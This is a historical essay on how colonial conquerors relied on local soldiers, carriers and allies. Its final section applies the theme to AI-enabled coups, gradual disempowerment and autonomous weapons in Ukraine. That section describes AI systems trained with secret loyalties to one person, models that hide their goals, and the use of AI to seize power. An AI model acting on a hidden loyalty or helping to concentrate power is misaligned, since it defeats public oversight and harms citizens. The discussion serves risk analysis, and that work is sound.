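Wissmann's troops went into battle after six days of training on land. At the camp of Abushiri bin Salim, who led the rising around Bagamoyo, the Sudanese stormed the palisades with bayonets, and more than 150 defenders died. New recruits could hardly have managed this after so little training. Wissmann had been able to hire men who already had much of the experience his army needed.

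But other governments and employers controlled the supply of outside recruits. The British authorities in Egypt stopped further recruitment in Cairo. In 1891 a second attempt to recruit in Portuguese territory failed because South African mining companies wanted the same men. The Germans then recruited from the peoples of their own colony, despite some reluctance among their officers. These recruits faced their first large test in January 1893 at Tabora, a trading town in the interior. Isike, the most powerful ruler of the surrounding Nyamwezi country, had repelled several German attacks. Lieutenant Tom von Prince stormed his fort with a force made up mostly of new local askaris.

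Sources differ on how quickly local men became the majority. Von Herff writes that East Africa became the main source of recruits soon after the first campaign, whereas 1914-1918-online's *Schutztruppe (East Africa, Southwest Africa, Cameroon)* (2014) states that the German colonial forces recruited mainly in other powers' colonies throughout the 1890s. The second account covers three colonies together, which may explain part of the difference.

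The Germans could not have conquered the interior with askaris alone. Friendly chiefs lent them *ruga-ruga*, men from the chiefs' private armies who fought for plunder. In October 1896 the Germans sent 100 askaris and 1,000 Chagga ruga-ruga from Kilimanjaro against the neighbouring Meru. Marealle, a minor Chagga chief, supplied ruga-ruga and made accusations against his rivals to German officers. After another campaign in 1900, the Germans executed eighteen Meru and Arusha leaders and other notables and made Marealle paramount chief of Kilimanjaro.

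### What an askari gained

Unlike the tirailleurs, askaris earned more than most people around them. Common estimates put their pay at up to 30 rupees a month, well above that of soldiers in the neighbouring British force. Michelle Moyd writes in *Askari* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that senior askaris used wages and plunder to become local "big men", with large households, livestock and sometimes land.

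Moyd argues in *Violent Intermediaries* (2014) that these soldiers were critical to making the colonial state. They policed the country around each *boma*, or fortified station, and supervised forced labour. In *M. R. Moyd*, a review of the book, Döring highlights how much a visible household mattered to a soldier's standing. Wives had some influence. They demanded to go on campaign, and a woman whose husband spent his pay on drink could complain to the German officer in charge. Other members of the household had less protection. Moyd cites a 1907 record of a senior askari taking a cash bridewealth payment for one of his female slaves.

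These households tied soldiers to the Germans more firmly than wages alone would have. A man's wives, dependants and animals were at the station, and he could not easily take them all if he deserted. Other Africans also had reason to take revenge on him if German rule collapsed. Von Herff thinks these pressures explain the askaris' long resistance to the British in the First World War better than the genius of their commander, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, to which German admirers attributed it.

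The later course of that war supports him, with a qualification. Most of the askaris who stayed to the end had belonged to the force before 1914 and so had the most to lose. Thousands of others deserted, died or were captured, and in 1917 the British formed two battalions to use captured askaris. Some of these men may have served Britain before, because many soldiers crossed the border and joined the Germans after the British disbanded a battalion in Nyasaland (now Malawi) in 1911. East Africa evidently had its own military labour market for experienced soldiers, though it was much smaller than India's.

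### The carriers

In much of tropical Africa, tsetse flies spread a disease that killed horses and oxen, so armies had to use human carriers instead of pack animals. Each Schutztruppe field company had its own contingent of carriers. In 1890 Emin Pasha, who had governed a province for Egypt before joining the Germans, marched inland with 100 askaris and 400 armed porters. Jean-Baptiste Marchand took only 150 tirailleurs on his expedition of 1896–99 from the Congo to the Nile, but he needed thousands of carriers along the way, some of them to move a dismantled steamer.

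The need to feed carriers also limited how far a column could go. A carrier with 25 kilograms of grain who eats one kilogram a day runs out after 25 days. If he has to deliver half his load to the soldiers and walk back, he can go only about six days from his base. A column on a longer march had to buy food or take it from villages, and taking it was often cheaper. Some of the destruction that colonial troops caused therefore began with their need for food.

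Some carriers were professionals, especially among the Nyamwezi, who had worked in the caravan trade for generations before the Germans came. Others went under guard. All of them faced the same danger as the soldiers. In August 1891 the Hehe, a people of the southern highlands, ambushed a German column at Lugalo and killed more than 200 askaris, ten Europeans and 96 porters. Colonial governments seldom counted such deaths carefully. Even for British East Africa in 1914–18, Hodges's *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-1918* found clear records of carrier recruitment only for Nyanza Province, which supplied about half the total. The number of carriers who died in the earlier wars of conquest probably cannot be recovered.

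### The Maji Maji war

In July 1905 people in the Matumbi hills, in the south-east of the German colony, rebelled against forced work on cotton plots. A prophet named Kinjikitile had been giving out medicine made with water, *maji* in Swahili, that was supposed to protect men from bullets. The Germans hanged him in August, but the medicine spread across roughly the southern third of the colony, uniting peoples who had never fought on the same side.

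Governor Gustav Adolf von Götzen had somewhat fewer than 2,000 askaris and several hundred police for a territory nearly twice the size of Germany, and few of them were in the south. The German government sent warships and a few hundred sailors and marines. Götzen recruited the rest of his men in Africa by enlisting more askaris and calling on chiefs for ruga-ruga.

On 30 August, about 60 askaris and several hundred local allies defended Mahenge against several thousand men. They had machine guns and shot many of the first attackers. After such defeats many rebels lost faith in the medicine and turned to ambushes, which made the war harder for the Germans to finish. In October Captain von Wangenheim advised Götzen that only hunger would make the rebels finally submit.

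The columns that went south that autumn acted on this view. Askaris took the grain they could use, burned the rest along with the villages, and drove off the livestock. In some districts they kept people from planting the next crop. German officers had trained them to move fast in small groups with little supervision, which suited this work. Such groups could destroy far more farms than a single large column, and an officer might not know what each one did. But starvation was German policy, so the lack of supervision explains only some of the suffering.

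The German side is usually said to have lost 15 Europeans, 73 askaris and 316 auxiliaries. More than three quarters of its dead were allied Africans who were not on the army's regular payroll. German officials estimated that 75,000 rebels and other Africans in the region died, while the Tanzanian historian Gilbert Gwassa put the number at up to 300,000, perhaps a third of the people in the area. Nobody had taken a proper census, and famine deaths are hard to separate from flight, so the true number could be far from either estimate. Even the lower estimate means that about 185 people died for each person killed on the German side.

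### Why strangers were dependable, and dangerous to civilians

A soldier who serves near home has relatives who can hide him if he deserts, and his officer may order him to shoot them. A Sudanese veteran at Bagamoyo had no such relatives nearby. He knew few people on the coast, and he depended on the Germans for food, pay and standing. A slave whom the French had bought might serve closer to his birthplace, but capture had already cut him off from his family, and a slave trader could seize him again if he ran away. Von Herff emphasises that the men who joined the Schutztruppe were often poor, of low status and without kin. The army gave them a group to belong to.

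The same isolation removed some of the ordinary limits on violence. A soldier who burned a village far from home would not have to live beside the survivors or answer to his own elders. If he took part of his pay in plunder, he gained from a raid even when it had no military purpose. Moyd's essay on the askaris of the Maji Maji war is titled "All people were barbarians to the askari".

By 1905 many of these askaris had been born in the colony. But a Nyamwezi soldier from the centre of the colony was almost as much a stranger in the Matumbi hills as a man from Cairo, and life at the stations separated soldiers further from other Africans. Recruiters could therefore get much of the effect of using foreign troops by moving local men a few hundred miles.

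Distance between soldiers and their victims does not explain all the brutality, however. The Chagga auxiliaries who plundered Meru country in 1896 and 1900 were close neighbours of the people they attacked, and old rivalries and the chance to take cattle were enough to motivate them. German and French officers also chose these tactics and rewarded the men who carried them out. Bugeaud's French conscripts had burned crops in Algeria just as vigorously.

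### Mutinies in the Congo

The Force Publique, the army of King Leopold II's Congo Free State, at first hired many Zanzibaris and West Africans. These recruits were expensive, and other colonial governments began to restrict recruitment, so from 1891 the state conscripted its own subjects through quotas that chiefs had to fill. It also enlisted freed captives and the followers of defeated or allied warlords.

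One of these warlords was Ngongo Lutete, who had fought for Swahili-Arab slave and ivory traders in the eastern Congo. In 1892 he changed sides and helped the state defeat them. The next year state officers accused him of treason and shot him after a hasty trial. Many of his men then served in the garrison at Luluabourg, in the south of the colony, under a commander known for harsh punishments. In July 1895 the soldiers killed the commander and several other Europeans and defeated some of the forces sent after them. The state broke up the main body that autumn, but small bands held out for years.

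A larger mutiny followed in February 1897. Baron Francis Dhanis was leading some 3,000 soldiers through the Ituri forest towards the Nile, where Leopold was trying to secure land. The men were exhausted and hungry, and many came from the same region as the Luluabourg mutineers. The advance guard killed most of its European officers and then routed Dhanis's own troops. The last large group of mutineers stayed in the Congo until 1900, when it crossed into German territory and gave up its weapons.

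The state survived because the mutineers had no secure source of ammunition, most other garrisons did not join them, and the state still had enough African soldiers to fight them. Afterwards it mixed men from different peoples in each unit and posted them away from home, as the British in India had tried to do after 1857. The Congo mutineers were dangerous partly because many had served the same leader, so they could act together once they were working for the people who had killed him.

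### The Sudanese mutiny in Uganda

Britain's Sudanese soldiers in Uganda are harder to reconcile with the idea that outsiders are loyal. Many had served Emin Pasha when he governed Equatoria, Egypt's southernmost province, where the Mahdi's victories cut them off. In 1891 Frederick Lugard, an officer working for a British trading company, enlisted them with their families. They had no home to return to and no ties to the people around them.

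By 1897 the British had been moving their Sudanese soldiers in Uganda from one campaign to another with little rest. The soldiers earned less than caravan porters from the coast, and their pay came late and often in cloth. In September the British ordered about 300 of them to join Major James Macdonald's expedition to the upper Nile. The soldiers did not know where they were going or for how long, and the British would not let them take most of their wives and children. They deserted, marched back into Uganda and seized a fort on the north shore of Lake Victoria, where they killed three British captives.

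The British disarmed other Sudanese troops at Kampala before they could join the mutiny. The British besieged the fort with Swahili soldiers, a few Indian troops and thousands of men from Buganda, the most powerful kingdom in the region. The mutineers escaped in January 1898, and the British caught and defeated their main force the next month. They then brought in more troops from India and raised the pay of the Sudanese who had stayed loyal. Buganda's chiefs had shown how badly the British needed them, and in 1900 they obtained an agreement that gave them large private estates.

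The Sudanese had depended on the British for almost everything, which made them reliable only as long as the British kept their side of the bargain. When an order threatened their families, they had no village or chief to turn to, but they had rifles, a shared language and their own officers. Recruiting outsiders made soldiers less likely to join a popular revolt but did little to keep them from mutinying.

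### How free the soldiers were

Officially, most askaris were volunteers who signed on for two to five years at good pay. Von Herff describes them as men who pursued their own interests with very limited choices, and rejects the idea that Europeans simply tricked them. This seems right for a Nyamwezi recruit who could have worked as a porter instead. It is less convincing for a man whom the Egyptian army had taken as a slave in his youth, because by 1889 soldiering might have been the only trade he knew.

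The tirailleurs who were bought as slaves had still less freedom. They could not refuse the sale, and they had to serve for twelve years or more before they could leave. They may well have preferred the army to their masters, but this is weak evidence of consent because they were compelled to serve either way.

Recruiters could also have local chiefs do the coercing. During the First World War, French officials gave village chiefs quotas of "volunteers", and the chiefs often sent younger sons, the poor or the sick. The 1914-1918-online survey of non-European soldiers says such men can fairly be called conscripts. Recruiters in the Congo had used the same method in the 1890s. A chief who met his quota kept his position and often got rid of people he could spare.

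How freely a man served also changed over his career. A slave who survived his first years in the army might become a sergeant with a household and re-enlist by choice. Askaris with rank and households to lose stayed with Lettow-Vorbeck until November 1918. The British then interned them in camps, where many died of influenza, and sent the survivors home without compensation.

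## Whether weapons, organisation, money or local cooperation decided the conquests

The share of local men in the conquering forces ranged from nearly all at the siege of Tenochtitlan to almost none in the German army that crushed the Herero. The table compares seven conquests by this share, which leaves out carriers, and by other factors that might explain the result.

| Conquest | Local share of the force | Weapons gap | Source of money | Divisions among the defenders | Result |
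|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | About 99% at the siege | Very large, but few guns | Private backers and plunder; allies supplied food | Tlaxcala and others fought the Aztecs | Victory in two years, after one disaster |
| Bengal, 1757–64 | 70% at Plassey, 88% at Buxar | Small, mainly in field guns | Company trade, then Bengal's taxes | The nawab's commanders and bankers conspired against him | Victory |
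| Maratha war, 1803 | 8 of 11 regular units at Assaye | Almost none | Indian taxes and loans | Holkar stayed out; officers defected | Victory with heavy losses |
| Algeria, 1830–47 | 10–16% | Small in muskets, larger in artillery | Mostly French taxpayers | Makhzen tribes joined the French | Victory after 17 years |
| Segu, 1890 | Almost 90% of regulars, plus allies | Large | The French state | Bambara against Tukulor | Victory with hardly a fight |
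| East Africa, 1889–1907 | About 90% at the start | Large | The German state | Chiefs lent their private armies | Victory, then a revolt and famine |
| South-West Africa, 1904–08 | A few per cent | Both sides had rifles; only the Germans had machine guns | German taxpayers | The Nama at first helped the Germans | Victory and genocide |

Europeans won all seven conquests with different shares of local soldiers, so no particular share was necessary for victory. The gap in weapons varied almost as much as the share of local soldiers, but the defenders were divided every time. Conquest may have required a divided enemy, though the pattern may mean little because most large regions have rival states or factions. A table of victories can't show which factor was decisive, because it has no failed conquests for comparison.

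### Steamboats, quinine and rifles

Historians of empire long wrote mainly about motives, such as trade, religion and national prestige. Daniel Headrick thought they had taken the means of conquest for granted. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981) he argued that steam engines, better firearms and medical advances played a major role in the nineteenth-century conquests of Asia and Africa. His *Imperialism and Technology* (2010), the introduction to a longer history, cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914.

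Steam gunboats could enter rivers and shallow seas that had been closed to sailing ships, and quinine kept more Europeans alive inland. Breech-loading rifles, which loaded from the rear, let a soldier reload lying down and fire several times as fast as a man who had to ram powder and ball down the muzzle. Magazine rifles and machine guns widened the gap further. At Omdurman in 1898, the British general Herbert Kitchener's army killed roughly 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men. By comparison, the Company's army killed about three men for each one it lost at Assaye, where the two sides had similar weapons.

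Headrick doesn't apply this argument to every conquest. He concludes that tactics and organisation explain the British conquest of India better than technology does. He also treats the high cost of conquering Algeria and a British defeat in Afghanistan as signs that Europeans had reached the limits of their older methods.

Etemad finds that technology played a marginal part in the conquests. His population figures support this, because more than 200 million people were already under colonial rule decades before breech-loading rifles came into use. In 1913 India alone probably still had more than half of all colonial subjects. Africa, where the new weapons made the most difference, had far more land than India but far fewer people. Industrial technology therefore explains much of the area that Europeans ruled in 1914 but much less of the population.

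The two historians also give different reasons why conquest cost Europe so little. Headrick thinks the revolution in firearms made expansion "cheap, easy, and rapid", whereas Etemad stresses local soldiers and colonial taxes. The German war in South-West Africa supports Etemad's explanation. The Germans had machine guns and modern artillery, but their mostly German army still made the war far more expensive than the usual colonial campaign. The same may not be true elsewhere, because South-West Africa was dry and nearly all supplies came by sea.

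### Drill, forts and warships

Geoffrey Parker places the European advantage much earlier. In *The Military Revolution* (1988), he argued that wars within Europe had produced a new way of fighting, which then helped Europeans to expand overseas. His *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022) dates the main changes on land. Guns could smash city walls by the 1430s, and fortresses could withstand such guns by the 1520s. Larger field armies appeared in the 1540s, and infantry with muskets began firing volleys in the 1590s. At sea, Europeans put heavy guns on ships that could cross oceans. Each change forced rivals to respond, so together the changes did more than any one invention could have. By 1775, Parker says, they had given relatively small groups of Europeans control of more than a third of the world's land.

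Forts could make up for small numbers. In 1511 about 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies stormed Melaka, a Malay trading city of more than 100,000 people that had no regular fortifications. Within a month they had built a timber castle, then replaced it with a stone one that was still part of the city's defences 130 years later. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, call the artillery fortress the only part of the military revolution that helped Europeans everywhere, because it let them hold what they had taken. A fortress also gave a small garrison time to wait for ships and look for allies.

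Subrahmanyam and Parker do not claim that the new methods explain the conquest of Mexico, since the Spaniards had no particular need of them against people who had neither steel nor guns. Europeans' opponents in Asia had both, and some had worked out the same methods. The Japanese warlord Oda Nobunaga used volleys from 3,000 gunners at the battle of Nagashino in 1575, about twenty years before the technique appeared in Europe. Subrahmanyam and Parker therefore think Europeans could expand against the most advanced Asian states only in a second phase, mostly after 1650, once competition with one another had pushed them to improve further.

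Buxar, where drilled infantry beat a much larger army, supports Parker's argument. But drill gave an army a large advantage only while its opponent lacked it, and Indian rulers soon had drilled infantry too.

Drill also depended on money. In *The Cambridge Illustrated History of Warfare*, Parker argues that the Western way of war rests on technology, discipline, an aggressive military tradition, a readiness to borrow ideas, and finance. He explains in *The Cambridge History of Warfare* that by discipline he means drill and long-term service. A ruler could keep men in service for years only by paying them regularly, so organisation and finance are hardly separate explanations.

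### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman asks why Europeans led in gunpowder weapons at all, since the technology came from China and armies across Eurasia used it expertly. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) he argues that competition between states cannot be the whole answer. He models war as a tournament between two rulers for a prize of value P, which might be territory or glory. A ruler who enters pays a fixed cost, b, for such things as a tax system. He then buys an amount of military force, z, at a cost of c per unit. His chance of winning is his share of the total force:

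z₁ / (z₁ + z₂)

If both rulers pay the same for each unit of force, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on force and has an even chance of winning. If one ruler's cost per unit triples, perhaps because his nobles resist taxation, his chance of winning falls to one in four, and the two rulers together buy half as much force. His expected gain, before the fixed cost b, falls from a quarter of the prize's value to a sixteenth. If that doesn't cover b, he stays out and there is no war.

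The amount of force matters because rulers learn by fighting. Each unit of force they buy gives them another chance to find a better gun, ship or drill, and rulers copy the best discovery before they fight again. Gunpowder technology therefore advances fastest where rulers fight often over a valuable prize, can raise money with similarly little political difficulty, and spend it on gunpowder weapons.

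Hoffman thinks only the rulers of western Europe met these conditions. China was often too dominant to have equal rivals. A review of his later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, adds that Chinese taxes were low and that defence against nomads left less money for the navy. War was constant in eighteenth-century India, but rulers struggled to raise money, which fits Tirthankar Roy's account of their finances.

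Hoffman's model explains where better weapons came from, but not why they led to conquest. Rulers elsewhere could buy the results of centuries of European wars without paying for the wars themselves, as Mysore and Sindhia did. Europeans could keep their lead only if they kept improving faster than others could copy them, or if the copiers ran out of money.

### Sharman on allies, deference and the sea

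The international relations scholar J. C. Sharman denies that Europeans had any general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. He points out in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. Small, often private forces did most of the early conquering, without the large state armies that fought in Europe.

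Sharman developed the argument in a book, *Empires of the Weak* (2019). In her review of the book, Kinkel (2019) recounts that European states did send large professional armies against the Ottoman Empire, in North Africa and eastern Europe, but lost more often than they won. The Omanis also captured Portuguese Mombasa in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications, according to a review in the Asian Review of Books.

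Sharman credits local allies and disease for the conquests in the Americas. For Asia and Africa he puts more weight on deference, meaning that Europeans submitted to stronger rulers in return for permission to trade. This worked because the Europeans wanted ports and sea routes, while rulers such as the Mughals drew their wealth from land and seldom fought for the ocean.

This is a good account of the East India Company's first 150 years, but it is much less useful for the conquest of Bengal, which began when the Company stopped deferring to the nawab. The Company won at Buxar before industrialisation could have given it better weapons. Both sides had Indian soldiers, but drill had already given the Company a real advantage on the battlefield.

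Sharman and Headrick mostly write about different centuries, so they disagree less than they might seem to. Headrick thinks the West had little technological lead in the fifteenth century, according to a review of his later book in Connections. Kinkel, who finds Sharman convincing, accepts that industry gave Europeans a real advantage between 1800 and 1950.

### Why the causes cannot be ranked

A sepoy in the East India Company's army was an Indian recruit who used a European weapon, drilled under European officers and drew his pay from Indian taxes. His victories depended on all of these together, so the credit can't be divided among them. The Spaniards and their allies probably needed each other to take Tenochtitlan, so historians can call either decisive.

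Money is hard to separate from the other causes because it bought both weapons and men. The East India Company paid for muskets, sepoys and the defection of Sindhia's officers from the same treasury. A historian who credits recruits for one victory and bribery for another may be describing the effects of the same revenue.

Local cooperation can also result from the invaders' strength. David Landes argued in *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (1981) that a large gap in power invites someone to exploit it, and that motives are secondary. Local leaders can see the gap too, and a chief who expects the invaders to win has good reason to join them early. Historians would then find many collaborators in successful conquests and few in failed ones, even if the collaborators had made no difference to the outcome.

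The order of events helps to separate cause from effect, because several allies supported conquerors who were not obvious winners. The Tlaxcalans first joined Cortés after three weeks of fighting had shown them what his weapons could do, but they renewed the alliance in July 1520, when he had just lost most of his men and all his cannon. The Jagat Seths backed the Company before Plassey. The Douair and Zmela joined the French in 1835, when France held little more than a few ports. The Sikh princes guarded the road to Delhi while the mutineers still held the city. These allies had local enemies, or positions of their own to protect.

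Other allies waited to see who was winning. Many Aztec subject towns changed sides only as Cortés advanced, and Bugeaud expected Algerians to stay loyal only while they thought France was winning. So early allies probably helped cause these victories, while many later ones joined because victory already looked likely.

### Comparisons that could separate them

A better test would change one factor and keep the others the same. The war of 1803 comes close to testing the effect of money, because the Company and the Marathas had similar weapons. According to RUSI's review of Cooper's book, conditions on the ground severely limited the use of European equipment such as pontoon bridges and siege ladders. Many of the guns that burst when fired were European-made, and Maratha sepoys were often better soldiers than the Company's. The Company, which had more revenue, still won. But it also bought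 its opponent's officers and faced only some of the Maratha rulers, so the war doesn't isolate the effect of revenue.

During the same years, Germany fought one war in South-West Africa with mostly German soldiers and another in East Africa with mostly African ones, and it won both. Local soldiers were therefore not necessary to defeat a small population, but they saved German lives. About 1,500 German soldiers died in South-West Africa, and only 15 Europeans died on the German side in East Africa. However, the opponents also differed, since many Herero and Nama had rifles, while most of the Maji Maji rebels had spears or old muskets.

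In Afghanistan the East India Company lost local cooperation while its army stayed much the same. The Company had taken Kabul in 1839, restored a former king, Shah Shuja, and paid the Ghilzai chiefs to keep the mountain passes to India open. In October 1841 British officials cut the payments to save money, and the chiefs closed the passes. Kabul revolted the next month. In January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers, most of them Indian, tried to retreat with about 12,000 camp followers, and nearly all of them died or were captured.

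Snow and bad generalship also contributed to this disaster. A second army fought its way back to Kabul that autumn, so the British could still win battles in Afghanistan, but they left within weeks because the government in India thought the country too expensive to hold. Evidently the Company could afford the occupation only with the chiefs' help.

At Adwa in 1896, Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army of about 17,000, some 40 per cent of them Eritrean askaris. Italy had modern weapons and a larger state budget, but Menelik had roughly 100,000 men, tens of thousands of modern rifles and the support of most of Ethiopia's regional lords. Because the Ethiopians were both well armed and largely united, Adwa can't show which mattered more. Italy came back in 1935 with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand men, and won at enormous expense.

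### After 1870

The weapons gap was widest in the decades after about 1870, yet most of the soldiers were still local. Egyptians and Sudanese made up about two thirds of Kitchener's army at Omdurman. Across the colonial armies as a whole, local soldiers still made up 70 per cent around 1913, even though the British had deliberately lowered their share in India after 1857.

A local recruit could fire a breech-loader as well as a European soldier and cost less to keep, so better weapons were no reason to use Europeans instead. Weapons also reduced the number of men needed to win a battle much more than the number needed to control a country. A small garrison with machine guns held Mahenge in 1905, but ending the Maji Maji war still took columns of African soldiers going from village to village.

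The widening gap did weaken the position of many allies. A conqueror with modern artillery needed spearmen less than Cortés had needed the Tlaxcalans, so he could offer them less. Tlaxcala kept its own council under Spanish rule, whereas the Bambara prince whom Archinard put on the throne of Segu was dead within two months. But some allies still won good terms, as Buganda's chiefs did for their help against the Sudanese mutineers.

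Control of weapons also gave Europeans power over their own recruits. After 1857, the British kept nearly all the artillery in India to themselves, and the Congo mutineers had no secure source of ammunition. A colonial army could therefore consist mostly of local soldiers and still depend on Europe for the equipment that made it effective.

Headrick continues his history past 1945, when the gap in equipment was in some ways larger than ever. France, the Soviet Union and the United States controlled the air in their wars against insurgents but still lost on the ground. Many of these insurgents had automatic rifles and foreign suppliers, so they were much better armed than the Herero or the Maji Maji rebels had been. Air forces also could not do the work that local soldiers, officials and informants had done for the colonial powers. As Robinson's theory of collaboration would predict, foreign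 armies could keep winning battles in a country after losing the partners they needed to govern it.

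## Whether AI would free a human ruler from needing soldiers and officials

Like colonial conquerors, rulers at home depend on people who can refuse an order, go on strike or change sides. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. One person or a small group might then seize power using AI in place of human supporters.

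### The argument step by step

Even a dictator can't run a country alone. Soldiers and police use force on his behalf, officials carry out his decisions, and workers produce the wealth he taxes. Any of these groups can limit his power. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so military coups are rare.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. Forethought has in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, hacking and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. If AI were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one developer might run between one and ten billion copies around the clock. Experts disagree about whether and when such systems will exist.

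Governments and armies would have strong reasons to use military robots. An army that kept its human soldiers might lose to one with faster and cheaper machines, and the threat of war could push governments to switch quickly. A leader has to win and keep a human soldier's loyalty, but an AI system's loyalty depends on how its developers train it. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief could demand that the robots obey him, and he would then control an army without having had to persuade anyone in it.

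A person seizing power would not have to automate all of his forces. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene. AI systems could then do the jobs of any workers who went on strike, and could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power.

The claim that AI would be loyal to a ruler is easy to doubt. Forethought accepts that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will want them to follow the law. Some of its scenarios therefore depend on vague rules. In one, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that programming such robots simply to obey the US president might currently be legal.

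### Secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors, including open loyalty to a leader and secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but really works for one person. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy robots that carried it. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but this deception is still basic and easy to detect. Hiding a loyalty in a leading model today would also take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice.

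The last risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. A few executives or officials with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over an army's robots, or secretly design and build their own. Forethought expects access to narrow as costs rise and as developers judge their best systems too dangerous to release. This has begun to happen. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to its own staff and selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That was a sensible precaution, but it left a private company to decide who could use the model.

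Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that AI makes executive coups in particular more plausible. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. He has to offer his supporters some justification at each stage, and he would need fewer supporters if AI systems did the work of government. This kind of coup could happen before robot soldiers exist.

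### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose power without anyone planning a coup. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because both need people to function. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also can't mistreat its soldiers' families too badly, and the soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Voting and protest matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

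Each of these reasons weakens as AI systems replace workers, officials and soldiers. Governments would adopt the systems for ordinary purposes, such as cutting costs or keeping up with rival states. Public services might even improve at first, with less crime and less petty corruption, while citizens gradually lost influence over the state. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems made more profitable use of them.

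Kulveit and colleagues point to states that can listen less to their citizens because they live on oil revenue rather than taxes. Norway is an exception, but it was a firmly established democracy before it found oil. This suggests that people should secure their political rights before AI takes over most of the work. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from 2026, notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still depended on many human workers, governments would still need people too.

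### Fighting

More effort has gone into automating fighting than any other job that colonial collaborators did. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, even if software helps steer it.

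By this definition, few weapons in the Russia-Ukraine war are autonomous. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that drones with AI targeting or guidance seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, though nobody has a reliable count. In one strike in November 2025, a Ukrainian operator chose a target, probably a Russian tank, and the drone guided itself there after losing contact with him.

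Ukrainian analysts who took apart a Russian drone called the V2U found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software. Versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator, so they apparently choose their own targets after launch. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators directed a different drone at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and its software chose what to hit, probably the propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the rule that humans must always choose the targets.

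Robots on the ground still depend heavily on people. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russian soldiers surrendering to Ukrainian robots and drones whose pilot was miles away. Another Ukrainian robot, armed with a machine gun, held a position for 45 days, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). In September 2026, Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* described mechanics preparing robots in a workshop and operators steering them from a command centre. The robots struggled with obstacles and could not clear a building or a trench as infantry can.

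Andrii Biletskyi commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, which uses more ground robots than any other. He wants them to replace a third of its frontline infantry by the end of 2026. He thinks robots could eventually replace up to half of the infantry but not all of it, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Замена пехоты на роботов*.

The enemy also hunts drone operators. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Ukraine wants operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants drones that need no operator. Until then, remote control makes soldiers safer, but they can still refuse orders. The Cipher Brief warns that human control may become nominal, because targets can appear faster than an operator can review them. An operator without time to examine targets has little chance to refuse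 an unlawful one.

### Supply

Robots have made faster progress as carriers. Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, most of them simple supply runs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). One battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of the Third Army Corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). His estimate covers only the most dangerous part of the supply line.

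The corps' robots moved nearly 4,000 tonnes in about 20,000 runs over a year, according to Censor.NET's *Biletskyi* (2026). Each run averaged about 200 kilograms, the load of eight African carriers at 25 kilograms each. Robots also need no food, whereas carriers ate part of their loads on the way, which limited how far colonial columns could march.

Most of these robots have a human operator too. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes one that drove nearly 20 kilometres by itself, but soldiers had first scanned the whole route with a laser. Ukraine's defence minister wants robots to take over all frontline logistics, according to Newsit.gr's *Ουκρανία* (2026). That seems realistic for the driving, though people would still have to build, repair and perhaps load the machines.

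### Policing, taxes and intelligence

Colonial police and soldiers had to go from village to village to find and arrest rebels. AI could do much of the looking by searching camera footage, messages and phone locations. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it puts pressure on the government. Arrests are harder to automate because today's robots can't reliably search a house, so for some years a ruler may be able to watch far more people than he can physically control.

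Tax collection would be easier to automate in a country where most payments are electronic. A modern tax office's records already contain much of the information for which the East India Company relied on Bengal's landlords. AI could check every return and single out the ruler's opponents for investigation. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't use because they lack the staff. AI would help much less in places where people grow their own food and trade in cash.

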